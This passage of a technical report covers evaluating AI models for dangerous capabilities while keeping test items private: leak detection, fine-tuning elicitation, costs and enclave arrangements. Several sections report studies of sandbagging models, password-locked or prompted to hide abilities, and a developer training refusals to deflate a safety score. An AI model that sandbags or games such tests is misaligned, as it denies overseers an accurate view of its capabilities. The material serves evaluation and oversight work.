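Such differences can easily mislead research on detecting training data. One widely used benchmark treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as text that models had trained on and articles from 2023 onward as text they hadn't. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that a simple classifier, which only counted words and used no language model, identified 94.7 percent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the newer ones. Methods that seemed to detect training data had mostly been picking up changes in writing over time.

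Removing duplicates from only one group can create a similar difference, which is another reason to remove them before the split. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends choosing a random matching set when a benchmark is built. Evaluators can write one afterwards, as the creators of GSM1k did for a well-known set of school math problems, but this is expensive.

Even a random split can put more easy items in one group. To check for this, the evaluator can use its own machines, where the questions stay private, to run an open-weight model that finished training before the upload. If that model already scores 6 points higher on the uploaded group, a similar gap in a later model is little evidence of a leak. The check also helps when the evaluator tests many models. Testing 20 clean models at the 5 percent level should produce about one false alarm, but an uneven split could produce several at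 once.

The 200 questions sent as prompts only can help to show where a leak came from.

| Uploaded with answers | Prompts only | Withheld | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Normal | Normal | The training file leaked |
| Normal | Raised | Normal | Logged prompts leaked |
| Raised | Raised | Normal | Both leaked |
| Raised | Raised | Raised | The model improved, or gains from a leak spread |

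A normal score on the prompts-only group is weak evidence that the logs stayed private, because questions without answers are less useful for training. Schaeffer and colleagues summarize earlier work in which models scored significantly higher when their training text contained the questions with the correct answers.

However, a developer could fill in the missing answers. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on half the questions from six benchmarks, with answers written by a stronger model. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by an average of 8.8 points over clean fine-tuning. They found no significant benefit when they used the questions only in a short period of reinforcement learning.

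### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique, meaningless sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators place in their data. Developers can search their training data for it and remove the documents that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on text that included it.

To detect leaks, *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches a 28-character string to every item in an unpublished part of its benchmark. It searches a model's output for an exact match, then for close matches in case the model has changed or omitted characters. The benchmark's public code repository also contains the string, so a model that recites it may have seen only the repository.

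An evaluator could avoid this ambiguity by making up a new string for each provider and never publishing it. It could put one string in the training file and a different one in the test prompts, so that a leaked string would identify its source. A string of 16 random hexadecimal digits has about 18 quintillion possible values, so a model would be very unlikely to guess it. The tuned copy may learn to recite the string, but that is expected and is not evidence of a leak.

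Developers don't reliably filter on canaries. The online post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can all reproduce the canary from BIG-bench, a large public benchmark. It also reports that Google has chosen to find and remove benchmark text by other means. Because this string is well known, a model that reproduces it may have learned it from a discussion of benchmarks without being trained on any test items.

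A secret string has the opposite weakness, because developers who don't know it can't use it to filter out the file. The evaluator could include the BIG-bench string to request that the file be excluded, and a secret string to reveal whether that failed. Neither will help if someone paraphrases the items, because paraphrasing would almost certainly remove the strings. The model may also have seen a string too few times to recite it. A model reciting a canary can therefore be good evidence of a leak, but its failure to do so proves very little.

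### Rephrased and half-finished items

The evaluator can also reword each uploaded item and check whether the model does worse on the new version. Comparing two versions of the same item makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose memorization adds 14 correct answers on the original 200 items, the 7-point effect that the comparison of groups would probably miss. If rewording also causes 10 random changes in each direction, 24 items go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, a difference that would be significant at the 5 percent level.

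Careless rewriting could make the items harder and produce the same pattern. Angulo and colleagues advise deciding in advance which kinds of changes to make, such as new names or numbers, and reporting scores on both versions. The evaluator can also reword some withheld items to measure how much rewording alone lowers accuracy.

This check fails if the developer trained on paraphrases, because the model may then have learned a solution that works for both versions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded test items matched GPT-4. Developers' own filters would probably also miss such items. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on the rewritten or equivalent problems they had found in Olmo 3's training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of them.

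An older approach looks for remembered wording. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, checked 31 open models on two public sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. They cut off each problem and its answer at five random points and tested whether the model could supply the next five tokens. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. To separate memory from general fluency, they compared these results with results on ChatGPT paraphrases of the same text.

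About half of the models showed signs of having trained on the benchmarks' practice problems, which is often legitimate. There were also hints of leaked test problems. For example, Qwen-1.8B correctly continued 25 problems from the MATH test set at all five points tested.

Xu and colleagues couldn't tell a model that had seen both the practice and the test problems from one that had seen neither, because each model's results would be similar across the two sets. A withheld group of problems removes that difficulty. Perplexity requires the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which closed services often don't provide. The continuation test needs only the model's output, so an evaluator could run it through an API unless the provider blocks the model from repeating its training text.

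### Membership inference

Membership inference uses statistics to judge whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers usually report its success as an AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random one outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested six such methods on open models whose training order is public. They took a model partway through training and compared text it had already been trained on with text scheduled to come next, so the two groups had no systematic differences. On the Pythia models, the methods scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

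More expensive methods do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 comparison models for each attack, some with a given text and some without it. For models trained on their data once, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to just under 0.70. Training one small model twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. An outside evaluator has neither the money nor the training data to do this for a leading closed model.

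However, the evaluator doesn't have to classify every item correctly, only to tell whether the model shows more signs of having seen the 200 uploaded items, as a group, than the 200 withheld ones. With groups of that size, an AUC above about 0.56 would be statistically significant. The inexpensive methods don't reach that threshold, and neither does a method that examines a model's internal activity. *Excess Separability* reports that the internal-activity method had an AUC of only 0.54 when the model had seen a text once and 0.52 when it had seen it twice.

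A leak is easier to detect just after a model has been fine-tuned on the leaked items, because the model has seen them recently and often. Wang, Li and colleagues found that several methods worked fairly well at that stage. After further training, all the methods they tested became less accurate, while much of the score inflation remained. Further training is a normal part of building a model, so this can happen even if the developer isn't trying to hide anything.

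### Rankings and safety tests

In a capability ranking, inflation matters when it affects some models more than others. If only one developer's model had trained on the leaked items, its true accuracy of 30 percent would appear as 44 percent, and it would overtake a rival that scored 38 percent without training on them. Equal exposure might still change the order, because larger models tend to benefit more from a leak.

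A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is bad for the developer. If a government required stricter safeguards for models that score at least 40 percent, the leak would push a model over that threshold even though the model could help with only 30 percent of such tasks in general. This error is on the cautious side, but it could delay a useful model or lead people to dismiss later warnings.

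A developer that trains its model to refuse the leaked questions would lower the model's score instead. If the model refuses a share $q$ of the leaked items regardless of whether it could answer them, and nothing else changes, its score becomes $a(1 - cq)$. With $a = 0.30$, $c = 1/3$ and $q = 0.9$, the score falls to 21 percent, and the model would seem to have lost nearly a third of its dangerous ability even though it was no less capable.

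The withheld questions would reveal this too, because the model would answer 3 percent of the uploaded questions correctly and 30 percent of the withheld ones, a 27-point gap in the opposite direction. An evaluator should therefore look for gaps in both directions and count refusals separately from wrong answers. If the model has learned to refuse the whole subject, it will score low on both groups and the comparison won't detect the problem. The evaluator would then have to fine-tune the model again to find out whether it still has the ability.

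## What do repeated elicitation runs cost, and which models can still be tuned?

At list prices from spring 2026, 60 supervised runs on GPT-4o would cost about \$1,800, and 60 two-hour reinforcement runs on OpenAI's o4-mini would cost about \$12,000. Replacing the test items would usually cost far more than either. Access is now a bigger obstacle than price, because OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027.

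### Why one run is not enough

A tuned model may score badly because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator trained it badly. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If the rate is too low, the model barely changes, and if too high, training can damage skills the model already had. The random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the examples, also affects the result. Evaluators therefore try several settings, repeat each with different seeds, and start again when a new model comes out.

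In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) show how much luck can affect elicitation results. They told Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to get multiple-choice questions wrong, which cut its score on the general knowledge test MMLU to about 27 percent. They then fine-tuned it on a few correct answers to bring the score back up, and repeated this five times for each amount of data.

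| Correct examples | Average score | Standard deviation across five trials |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.6% | 19.3 points |
| 8 | 66.0% | 13.1 points |
| 16 | 73.8% | 2.0 points |

A run with four examples that scored one standard deviation below average would have scored about 44 percent, and an evaluator who stopped there would have underestimated the model by about 30 points. A single run with 16 examples would have been fairly reliable. The extra examples did not raise every model's average. Mistral-24B averaged about 68 percent with either 4 or 16 examples, but its results varied less with 16.

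The choice of training method can also determine whether elicitation succeeds. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) had trouble getting PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to work in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, but simpler methods recovered much of the ability on some of the same tasks.

If an evaluator runs many tuning jobs and picks the best model by its test score, that score can overstate the model's ability. Suppose 15 tuned models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will on average be about 3.5 points above the true level. The evaluator should choose among the models with a separate validation set and use the test set only to score the chosen one. Niyigaba and colleagues chose all their settings on 400 questions that they kept out of the final test.

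### How many items does elicitation need?

The number of items affects both privacy and cost. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to hide an ability, because the researchers then know how well the model can really do.

Greenblatt and colleagues built "password-locked" models, which answer well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using models of about seven billion parameters and three random seeds. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and math problems, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution.

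The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the tuned models did better than Llama 7B but often fell well short of their own full ability, no matter how many examples they were trained on. An evaluator therefore can't always save money by replacing its experts' answers with those of a cheap model.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one method, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, but much less in math when the locked model was imitating a model that rarely solved problems.

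A more recent paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), made the test harder by pitting two teams against each other. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic formed a red team, which trained five models, and a blue team, which had to work out which ones were hiding abilities. Two of the five were, and fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, repeated many times, brought out the full ability of both. For the second model, whose only hidden skill was solving a set of hacking challenges, the researchers confirmed this after the game. The blue team had 80 person-hours for this phase and ran out of time to set up training for tasks that involve tools.

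That training also seems to have done more than uncover hidden ability. It raised the second model's hacking score by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. It also raised an honest model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 10 points. The blue team kept whichever training pass gave the largest gain on the evaluation, so part of these gains may be luck. An evaluator measuring a model's maximum ability would want to count any real improvement, but couldn't conclude from a gain that the model had been hiding something.

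#### Can harmless items stand in for hazardous ones?

If training a model on one subject also brings out its ability in another, the evaluator could upload harmless items and keep the hazardous ones private. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training often carries over in this way. Training on one branch of math recovered full performance on the others, and training on some MMLU subjects improved performance on the rest, though less evenly.

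One model in the auditing game hid its ability on many tasks, and training it on almost any one of them helped with the others. The second model hid only its hacking skill, and training on other tasks did almost nothing to reveal it. Training the two models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help, and generally lowered their scores. Removing refusals therefore won't always help as much as it did in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, where it accounted for much of the gain in biology. A model that answers willingly may still underperform on one dangerous subject, and harmless training items might not reveal this.

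#### When fine-tuning fails

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and direct changes to a model's internal activity as ways to bring out hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could work but the internal changes failed, and Hofstätter's group recommended fine-tuning. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter's group also made models whose abilities were harder to bring out by adding "circuit breaking" to a password lock, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing.

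Two later papers report conflicting results on how well fine-tuning works on these models. Le and colleagues locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores. On a circuit-broken model they built themselves, it recovered at most 19 percent. Niyigaba and colleagues used the models from *The Elicitation Game* and found nearly the reverse.

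| Model from *The Elicitation Game* (Mistral base version) | Score after full fine-tuning | Score with five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked | 28% | 58% |
| Password-locked and circuit-broken | 58% | 27% |

The two groups trained different models with different settings, and either difference could explain the conflict. But in both papers, fine-tuning failed on a model that had the ability, so a failed run is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, even if the evaluator repeats it with several seeds.

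The last column is also a reason to try examples in the prompt before paying for a tuning job. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, prompting with five examples scored 73 percent without training, about as good as fine-tuning on 16. Prompting still sends the provider a few answers, but zero data retention can apply to them.

All these models had an ability that someone had artificially locked, and such a lock may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some tiny models with the lock in place from the start, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock. They also warn that their results are weaker evidence about ordinary underperformance, where the right behaviour may be less familiar to the model. A model that has to learn an unfamiliar tool might need hundreds of examples.

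An evaluator can handle this uncertainty by uploading its items in stages. It could start with 10, the minimum for OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service, then go to 50, and upload all 200 only if the validation score is still rising. If it stops at 50, the provider never receives the other 150 answers.

### A budget for 60 runs

Suppose the evaluator has four tests like the one in the earlier example, covering four subjects, and uploads 200 items from each. An item with its answer averages 2,000 tokens, and each run makes three passes over the file:

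$$200 \times 2{,}000 \times 3 = 1.2 \text{ million tokens}$$

With five settings, three seeds and four subjects, the evaluator needs 60 runs, which use 72 million training tokens in total. The table is based on the assumptions that the provider charges for every pass and that a reinforcement run takes two hours.

| Model or service | List price | One run | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, supervised | \$3 per million tokens | \$3.60 | \$216 |
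| GPT-4o, supervised | \$25 per million tokens | \$30 | \$1,800 |
| Predibase, which hosts open-weight models | \$0.50 to \$8 per million tokens | \$0.60 to \$9.60 | \$36 to \$576 |
| o4-mini, reinforcement | \$100 per hour | \$200 | \$12,000 |

The GPT-4o mini price comes from Hakaru's *AI Fine-Tuning Cost Calculator* of April 2026. CostBench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026*, checked in May, lists the same GPT-4o price as Hakaru. CostBench's June price range for Predibase is only a rough guide because the price depends on the model.

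OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives the hourly rate for o4-mini and says that OpenAI prorates the charge. VentureBeat reports that the bill covers time spent generating answers, grading them, updating the model and validating it, but not time spent on queues or safety checks. If an OpenAI model does the grading, the customer pays for its tokens separately. An evaluator whose training file fails the safety screening would therefore pay nothing for training, but would presumably still owe for the hours used if OpenAI blocked the model after training.

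#### Sampling and hosting

The evaluator also pays to test the tuned models. Asking each of the 60 models 200 questions would produce 12,000 replies. At 1,000 tokens per question and 1,000 per reply, this would cost about \$18 with tuned versions of GPT-4o mini. In August 2026, OpenAI charged \$4 per million input tokens and \$16 per million output tokens for tuned versions of o4-mini. Its replies include long reasoning, so at 5,000 tokens per reply the same test would cost about \$1,000.

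Long tasks in which the model uses tools can cost much more. If each attempt produced 500,000 tokens, 12,000 attempts on tuned versions of o4-mini would cost \$96,000 for output alone, eight times as much as the training. The evaluator could reduce this by comparing all 60 models on 40 validation tasks per subject and running the full test only on the best setting for each subject. With three seeds, that leaves 12 models for the full test and reduces the total to 4,800 attempts, or about \$38,000.

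Some cloud companies also charge by the hour to keep a tuned model available. At a hypothetical \$2 an hour, leaving all 60 models running for a day would cost \$2,880. Testing each one within an hour and then shutting it down would cost \$120 and let the evaluator delete the tuned weights sooner.

#### Discounts and credits

In July 2026, OpenAI charged customers who shared their data half as much as other customers for queries to tuned versions of o4-mini, but the same \$100 an hour for training. In the budget above, sharing data would save an evaluator about \$500 out of \$13,000, or 4 percent, which is too little to justify giving OpenAI a private test.

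Free credits from a developer needn't involve sharing data, but they make the evaluator financially dependent on the company it is testing. They also pay only for computing, not for experts or staff, which are the highest costs. If the 80 person-hours in the auditing game cost \$60 each, labour for that phase cost \$4,800, more than twice the price of 60 supervised runs on GPT-4o.

### What new items cost

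The evaluator uploads 800 training items across the four subjects. Computing is the larger expense only if each item costs less to produce than its share of the computing bill, which is \$2.25 for supervised runs on GPT-4o and about \$16 for reinforcement runs on o4-mini, including the queries. An expert earning \$60 an hour would have to write and check each item in less than 16 minutes to stay below \$16, and hard questions with worked answers take much longer than that.

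If a 600-item test cost \$300,000 to write, each item cost \$500. Replacing the 800 uploaded items would then cost \$400,000, about 30 times as much as the reinforcement runs. Replacing the 800 test questions as well would bring the total to \$800,000. An evaluator that did this for every new model would soon spend more on questions than on everything else.

Because the elicitation set exists to train models, the evaluator can usually keep using it even if a later model has already trained on it. Such a model would already be partly tuned, so its score before fine-tuning would be misleading, but its score afterwards would be less affected. The test questions need to stay out of training data, and the evaluator could keep using them until a comparison with the withheld set suggests a leak.

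A leaked elicitation set could still raise the test score a little, because gains from a leak can spread to similar questions. Replacing hazardous items doesn't undo a leak, so the evaluator should focus on uploading fewer of them.

### What repeated runs expose

The provider learns almost nothing new about the test when an evaluator repeats a run with the same file. The evaluator can upload the 200 items for a subject once and use that file for all 15 runs. The evaluator can also vary the amount of data without exposing more items by training on subsets of the same 200.

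Repeated runs leave more copies of the model in OpenAI's storage. At three checkpoints per supervised job, 60 runs could leave 180. The training file also stays in storage until the last run is finished. An evaluator can limit both by running the jobs close together and deleting each checkpoint once it has the results. Reinforcement jobs reveal more if the evaluator changes the grader between runs, because the provider sees several versions of the evaluator's grading rules.

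Sending new items or using new providers increases exposure much more than repeating runs with the same items and provider. Uploading a second set of 200 items doubles the number of answers the provider holds. Sending the first set to two more providers reveals no more answers, but three companies then have to protect them. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 2 percent to about 6 percent. An evaluator that wants to compare models from several developers may have to accept this added risk. It could instead give each provider a different set, so that it can trace a leak and no company holds every item, but this requires more items and makes the comparison less exact.

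### Which models can still be tuned

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, and the models that customers tuned on it will disappear along with the originals.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never run a fine-tuning job can no longer start one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that haven't queried a tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs either |
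| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI's evaluation tool shuts down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

The 60-day rule is awkward for evaluators, who might fine-tune only when an important new model comes out. An evaluator that ran its last job in March and then moved on to other work would have lost access in July. One that still has access could tune GPT-4.1 on 5 January, but would have only nine days to test the result. After that, neither the evaluator nor anyone checking its findings could repeat the test through the standard API. OpenAI says customers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model. Without that capacity, the evaluator needs to save every reply before the shutdown.

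It is unclear whether o4-mini, the only model on OpenAI's price list for reinforcement tuning, is still available. In the May 2026 forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer wrote that the model was due to shut down later in the year. In August, OpenAI still listed a price for tuning it. By mid-November, the model wasn't on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which could mean that no shutdown was planned or that it had already happened.

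Tuning may remain available longer through Microsoft than through OpenAI. According to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), on Microsoft's Foundry blog, existing customers could keep tuning those two models until at least the end of September 2026 (the post gives the impossible date of 31 September), and their tuned versions would run until 31 March 2027. For GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and o4-mini, Microsoft planned to allow tuning until it retired the original model, and to keep the tuned versions running for another year. The post did not mention restricting these models to existing customers. An evaluator shut out by OpenAI might therefore still be able to tune GPT-4.1 through Microsoft, though Microsoft may have changed its plans since the February post.

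Google and Amazon decide separately which models customers can tune on their clouds. Either may host a model without offering fine-tuning for it, so an evaluator interested in Gemini or Claude needs to check that the exact version can be tuned before writing any items.

### What an older model can show about a newer one

The OpenAI models in Microsoft's post date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, and its strongest models are newer still. An evaluator that can tune only GPT-4.1 is measuring a model that few people will worry about in 2027.

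Tuning an older or smaller model can still help the evaluator check whether the grader works, find errors in the training file, and estimate roughly how many examples the task needs. The evaluator can do this work on its own machines with an open-weight model. It would then need fewer runs if a developer later gave it brief access to a new model.

If a tuned GPT-4.1 can complete a dangerous task, a newer, stronger model from the same developer probably could too with similar training, unless the developer had removed the relevant knowledge. The newer model may also succeed where GPT-4.1 fails.

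The size of the gain from tuning is harder to carry over from one model to another. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, fine-tuning worked about equally well on models of very different sizes, but all had the same kind of artificial lock. When Niyigaba and colleagues prompted models to underperform and then fine-tuned them on four examples, MMLU scores rose by 44 points for Mistral-24B and 36 for Qwen3-32B, but by only 15 for GPT-OSS-20B, whose score had dropped less. If tuning adds 10 points to an old model's score, the evaluator therefore can't assume it would add 10 to a new model's, because the new model may already perform at nearly its full ability or may be much further below it than the old one was.

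## Which arrangements keep test data from the provider?

An evaluator can train on its real items without showing them to anyone by fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own machines. For a closed model, a secure enclave (hardware that encrypts data in use and proves which software it is running) could be almost as private, but in the known public trials, models have only answered questions inside enclaves and have not been trained there. The other arrangements replace the sensitive items with less sensitive ones or limit what the provider may do with the real items.

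The table runs roughly from the cheapest arrangement to the most demanding.

| Arrangement | What it hides from the provider | What it can cost the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in tasks | The real training items, but not the test questions | Training may not carry over to the real subject |
| Disposable elicitation set | Nothing the evaluator uploads, but a leak does less damage | Fewer items for testing |
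| Open-weight model on the evaluator's machines | Everything | The score describes a different model |
| Negotiated contract | Nothing from the provider's systems; it limits which people may look | Nothing |
| Tuning by the developer | The evaluator's worked answers | The developer may do the tuning badly |
| Work on the developer's premises | Everything, if the machine is truly isolated | Less time to repeat failed runs |
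| Secure enclave | Everything, if the hardware and software are sound | Failed runs are harder to diagnose |

### Stand-in tasks and disposable sets

The easiest protection is to train on tasks that don't need to be secret. An evaluator testing whether a model can plan work with a dangerous pathogen could upload published protocols for harmless bacteria, in the same format as its real test, and withhold its 200 hazardous worked answers. The provider would still receive the 200 test questions when the evaluator scored the tuned model, though zero data retention can stop it from storing them.

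Stand-ins may not bring out the ability the evaluator wants to measure. In the auditing game described earlier, training on other tasks did almost nothing to reveal one model's hidden hacking skill. A model may also have already trained on the published tasks, so it may learn little from them.

The evaluator can estimate how much improvement is lost by using stand-ins if it tunes an open-weight model on its own machines, once on the real items and once on the stand-ins. If that model scores 30 percent before tuning, 48 percent after training on the real items and 44 percent after training on the stand-ins, then the stand-ins recovered 14 of the 18 points. A closed model may respond differently, so the evaluator should report its score after stand-in training as a minimum and not adjust it upwards.

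If training requires real items, the evaluator can write a disposable set, which it uploads for training and never uses to score a model. Fifty disposable items would cost \$25,000 at the \$500 an item in the earlier example. The experts who write them should not be the ones who wrote the test items, and they should use different source material, because training on leaked items can also raise scores on similar ones. A disposable set protects the measurement, but a leak of hazardous items would be just as dangerous to the public.

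### Open-weight models on the evaluator's own machines

If the evaluator downloads a model and tunes it on its own hardware, no provider receives the elicitation set, the test questions or the tuned weights, and nobody can reject the training file or block the tuned model. But the tuned model's score is only indirect evidence about any closed model.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to test a model on private data. It notes that when the data's owner hosts the model, everyone else has to trust that owner to run the test correctly.

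Training needs much more memory than testing. A common training recipe takes about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights, the gradients (numbers that show how to change each weight) and the optimiser state (running averages carried from one training step to the next). Answering questions takes about 2 bytes per parameter. A graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory could therefore run a model of up to about 40 billion parameters but fully train one of only about 5 billion, before counting the memory that the text takes up. Training a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed narrows this gap.

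### Contracts that limit who may look

Developers sometimes give outside evaluators better terms than ordinary customers get. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, versions with fewer safeguards, and "zero-data retention where needed". Since zero data retention doesn't cover fine-tuning files, a contract for elicitation needs separate clauses for them.

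Such a contract could name the employees who may open the file and set a date for deleting it, along with validation records, checkpoints and any backups. It could also ban using the file for training or internal testing, and ban writing similar items. Charnock and colleagues list controls that developers can place on visiting evaluators, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each role needs, and records of who opened which files. An evaluator could ask the developer to apply the same controls to its own staff.

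The contract excerpts OpenAI has published mostly protect OpenAI. They define the evaluator's "Work Product" as OpenAI's confidential information and require OpenAI's approval before the evaluator publishes. They exempt information the evaluator can show it already had, which probably covers an existing benchmark. Test items written during the project are less clearly exempt, so an evaluator should get a written statement that it still owns them. Another excerpt ends the duty of secrecy two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. If that clause also applies to what the evaluator discloses, a benchmark meant to last five years would need a longer term.

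Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators have little power to negotiate better terms, because outside evaluations are voluntary and a developer that dislikes the conditions can refuse. A contract doesn't reduce the evaluation's validity, because the evaluator trains the actual model on its real items, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to honor the contract.

### Letting the developer do the tuning

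The evaluator can instead write a specification and let the developer tune the model on the developer's own data. The specification might name the skill, the training method and the number of examples. The developer then gives the evaluator access to the tuned model, and the evaluator sends it the test questions. The worked answers from the evaluator's experts never leave the evaluator's machines, but the developer learns from the specification what the test measures.

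A developer can often do worst-case tuning of its own model better than a customer could through a commercial service. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case tuning of gpt-oss rather than repeat it because, it said, few organizations outside the major companies have the necessary equipment and expertise. Over several weeks, the reviewers received records of the model's attempts and details of the training, and their recommendations changed the final method.

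A developer has little reason to work hard at making its own model look dangerous, which puts the validity of the results at risk. Even an honest team might stop after a mediocre run. The evaluator can guard against this by requiring a minimum gain on a published test of the same skill. If tuning adds 15 points for an open-weight model and only 2 for the developer's, the evaluator can reasonably ask for another attempt, though the closed model may have had less room to improve. The evaluator should choose the published test after training has finished, or the developer could train for that test alone.

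### Working on the developer's premises

Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site work the best format for evaluations that need deep access to a model, because the developer keeps full control of its weights. This arrangement protects the developer's secrets but not necessarily the evaluator's. If the evaluator loads its test items onto the developer's ordinary servers, the developer still receives them.

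To hide the items, the two sides would need a machine that neither could secretly copy from. The developer could load the weights onto a server and disconnect it from every network. The evaluator would then load its items from an encrypted drive, run the training and testing, and leave with only the agreed results. Both would watch someone destroy the server's disks. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer had not altered the machine beforehand.

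Sixty two-hour runs, one after another, would keep such a server busy for five full days, which could be all the time that some outside evaluators have had. According to Charnock and colleagues, other industries already use supervised document rooms, escorts and background checks for this kind of work, though arranging them takes a developer's staff time.

Cross-border evaluations are harder to arrange. Tlaie and Farrell warn that governments may see foreign inspectors as potential spies, and that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to set common rules. They suggest voluntary visits in the meantime.

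A neutral organization could also host both the model and the test. Bucknall and colleagues think this would need no new technology but might be politically difficult, because the developer would have to give up some control. The developer would probably also have to let its weights leave the company. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

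### How a secure enclave works

An enclave replaces the neutral organization with a computer that neither side can look into. Trask and colleagues describe how an evaluator and a developer could use one:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
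2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud company that owns the machine would see only scrambled data if it inspected the memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report that contains all the fingerprints.
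4. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software and should get identical fingerprints. Each side also checks the manufacturer's signature and makes sure that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
5. Only if everything matches does the developer send its weights and the evaluator its test, each through an encrypted connection tied to that report.
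6. Both sides approve the code that will run. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The fourth step matters most to an evaluator because encryption alone would hide the test from the cloud company but not from the developer's own program, which has to read the questions to answer them. The evaluator needs to know that this program can't send the questions anywhere else.

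Developers don't want to publish that program, because it contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer hide parts of it. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can hide parts of its marking code in the same way.

The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak, if any layer of the software has a serious flaw, or if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer collude. Nvidia's GPU security design also doesn't cover side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use.

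### From TRUCE to the Gemini pilot

In *TRUCE*, Rajore and colleagues measured how much an enclave slows testing by running four models on an Nvidia H100 GPU with and without its confidential mode. They also tried secure multi-party computation, a purely mathematical method that lets two computers work on a problem together without revealing their data to each other.

| Model | Seconds per item, ordinary machine | In an enclave | With multi-party computation |
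|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 |
| Airavata | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 |

The enclave slowed the largest model, Llama 2 7B, by about 1 percent. Multi-party computation took more than 200 times as long and required the two computers to exchange about 39 gigabytes per item. For 200 test questions, that would be nearly 8 terabytes. The method also assumes that both sides know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret.

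Also in 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried out an enclave with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset, but didn't train a model in the enclave. Neither the model nor the data needed much protection. Bucknall and colleagues note that the evaluator could see the model's architecture.

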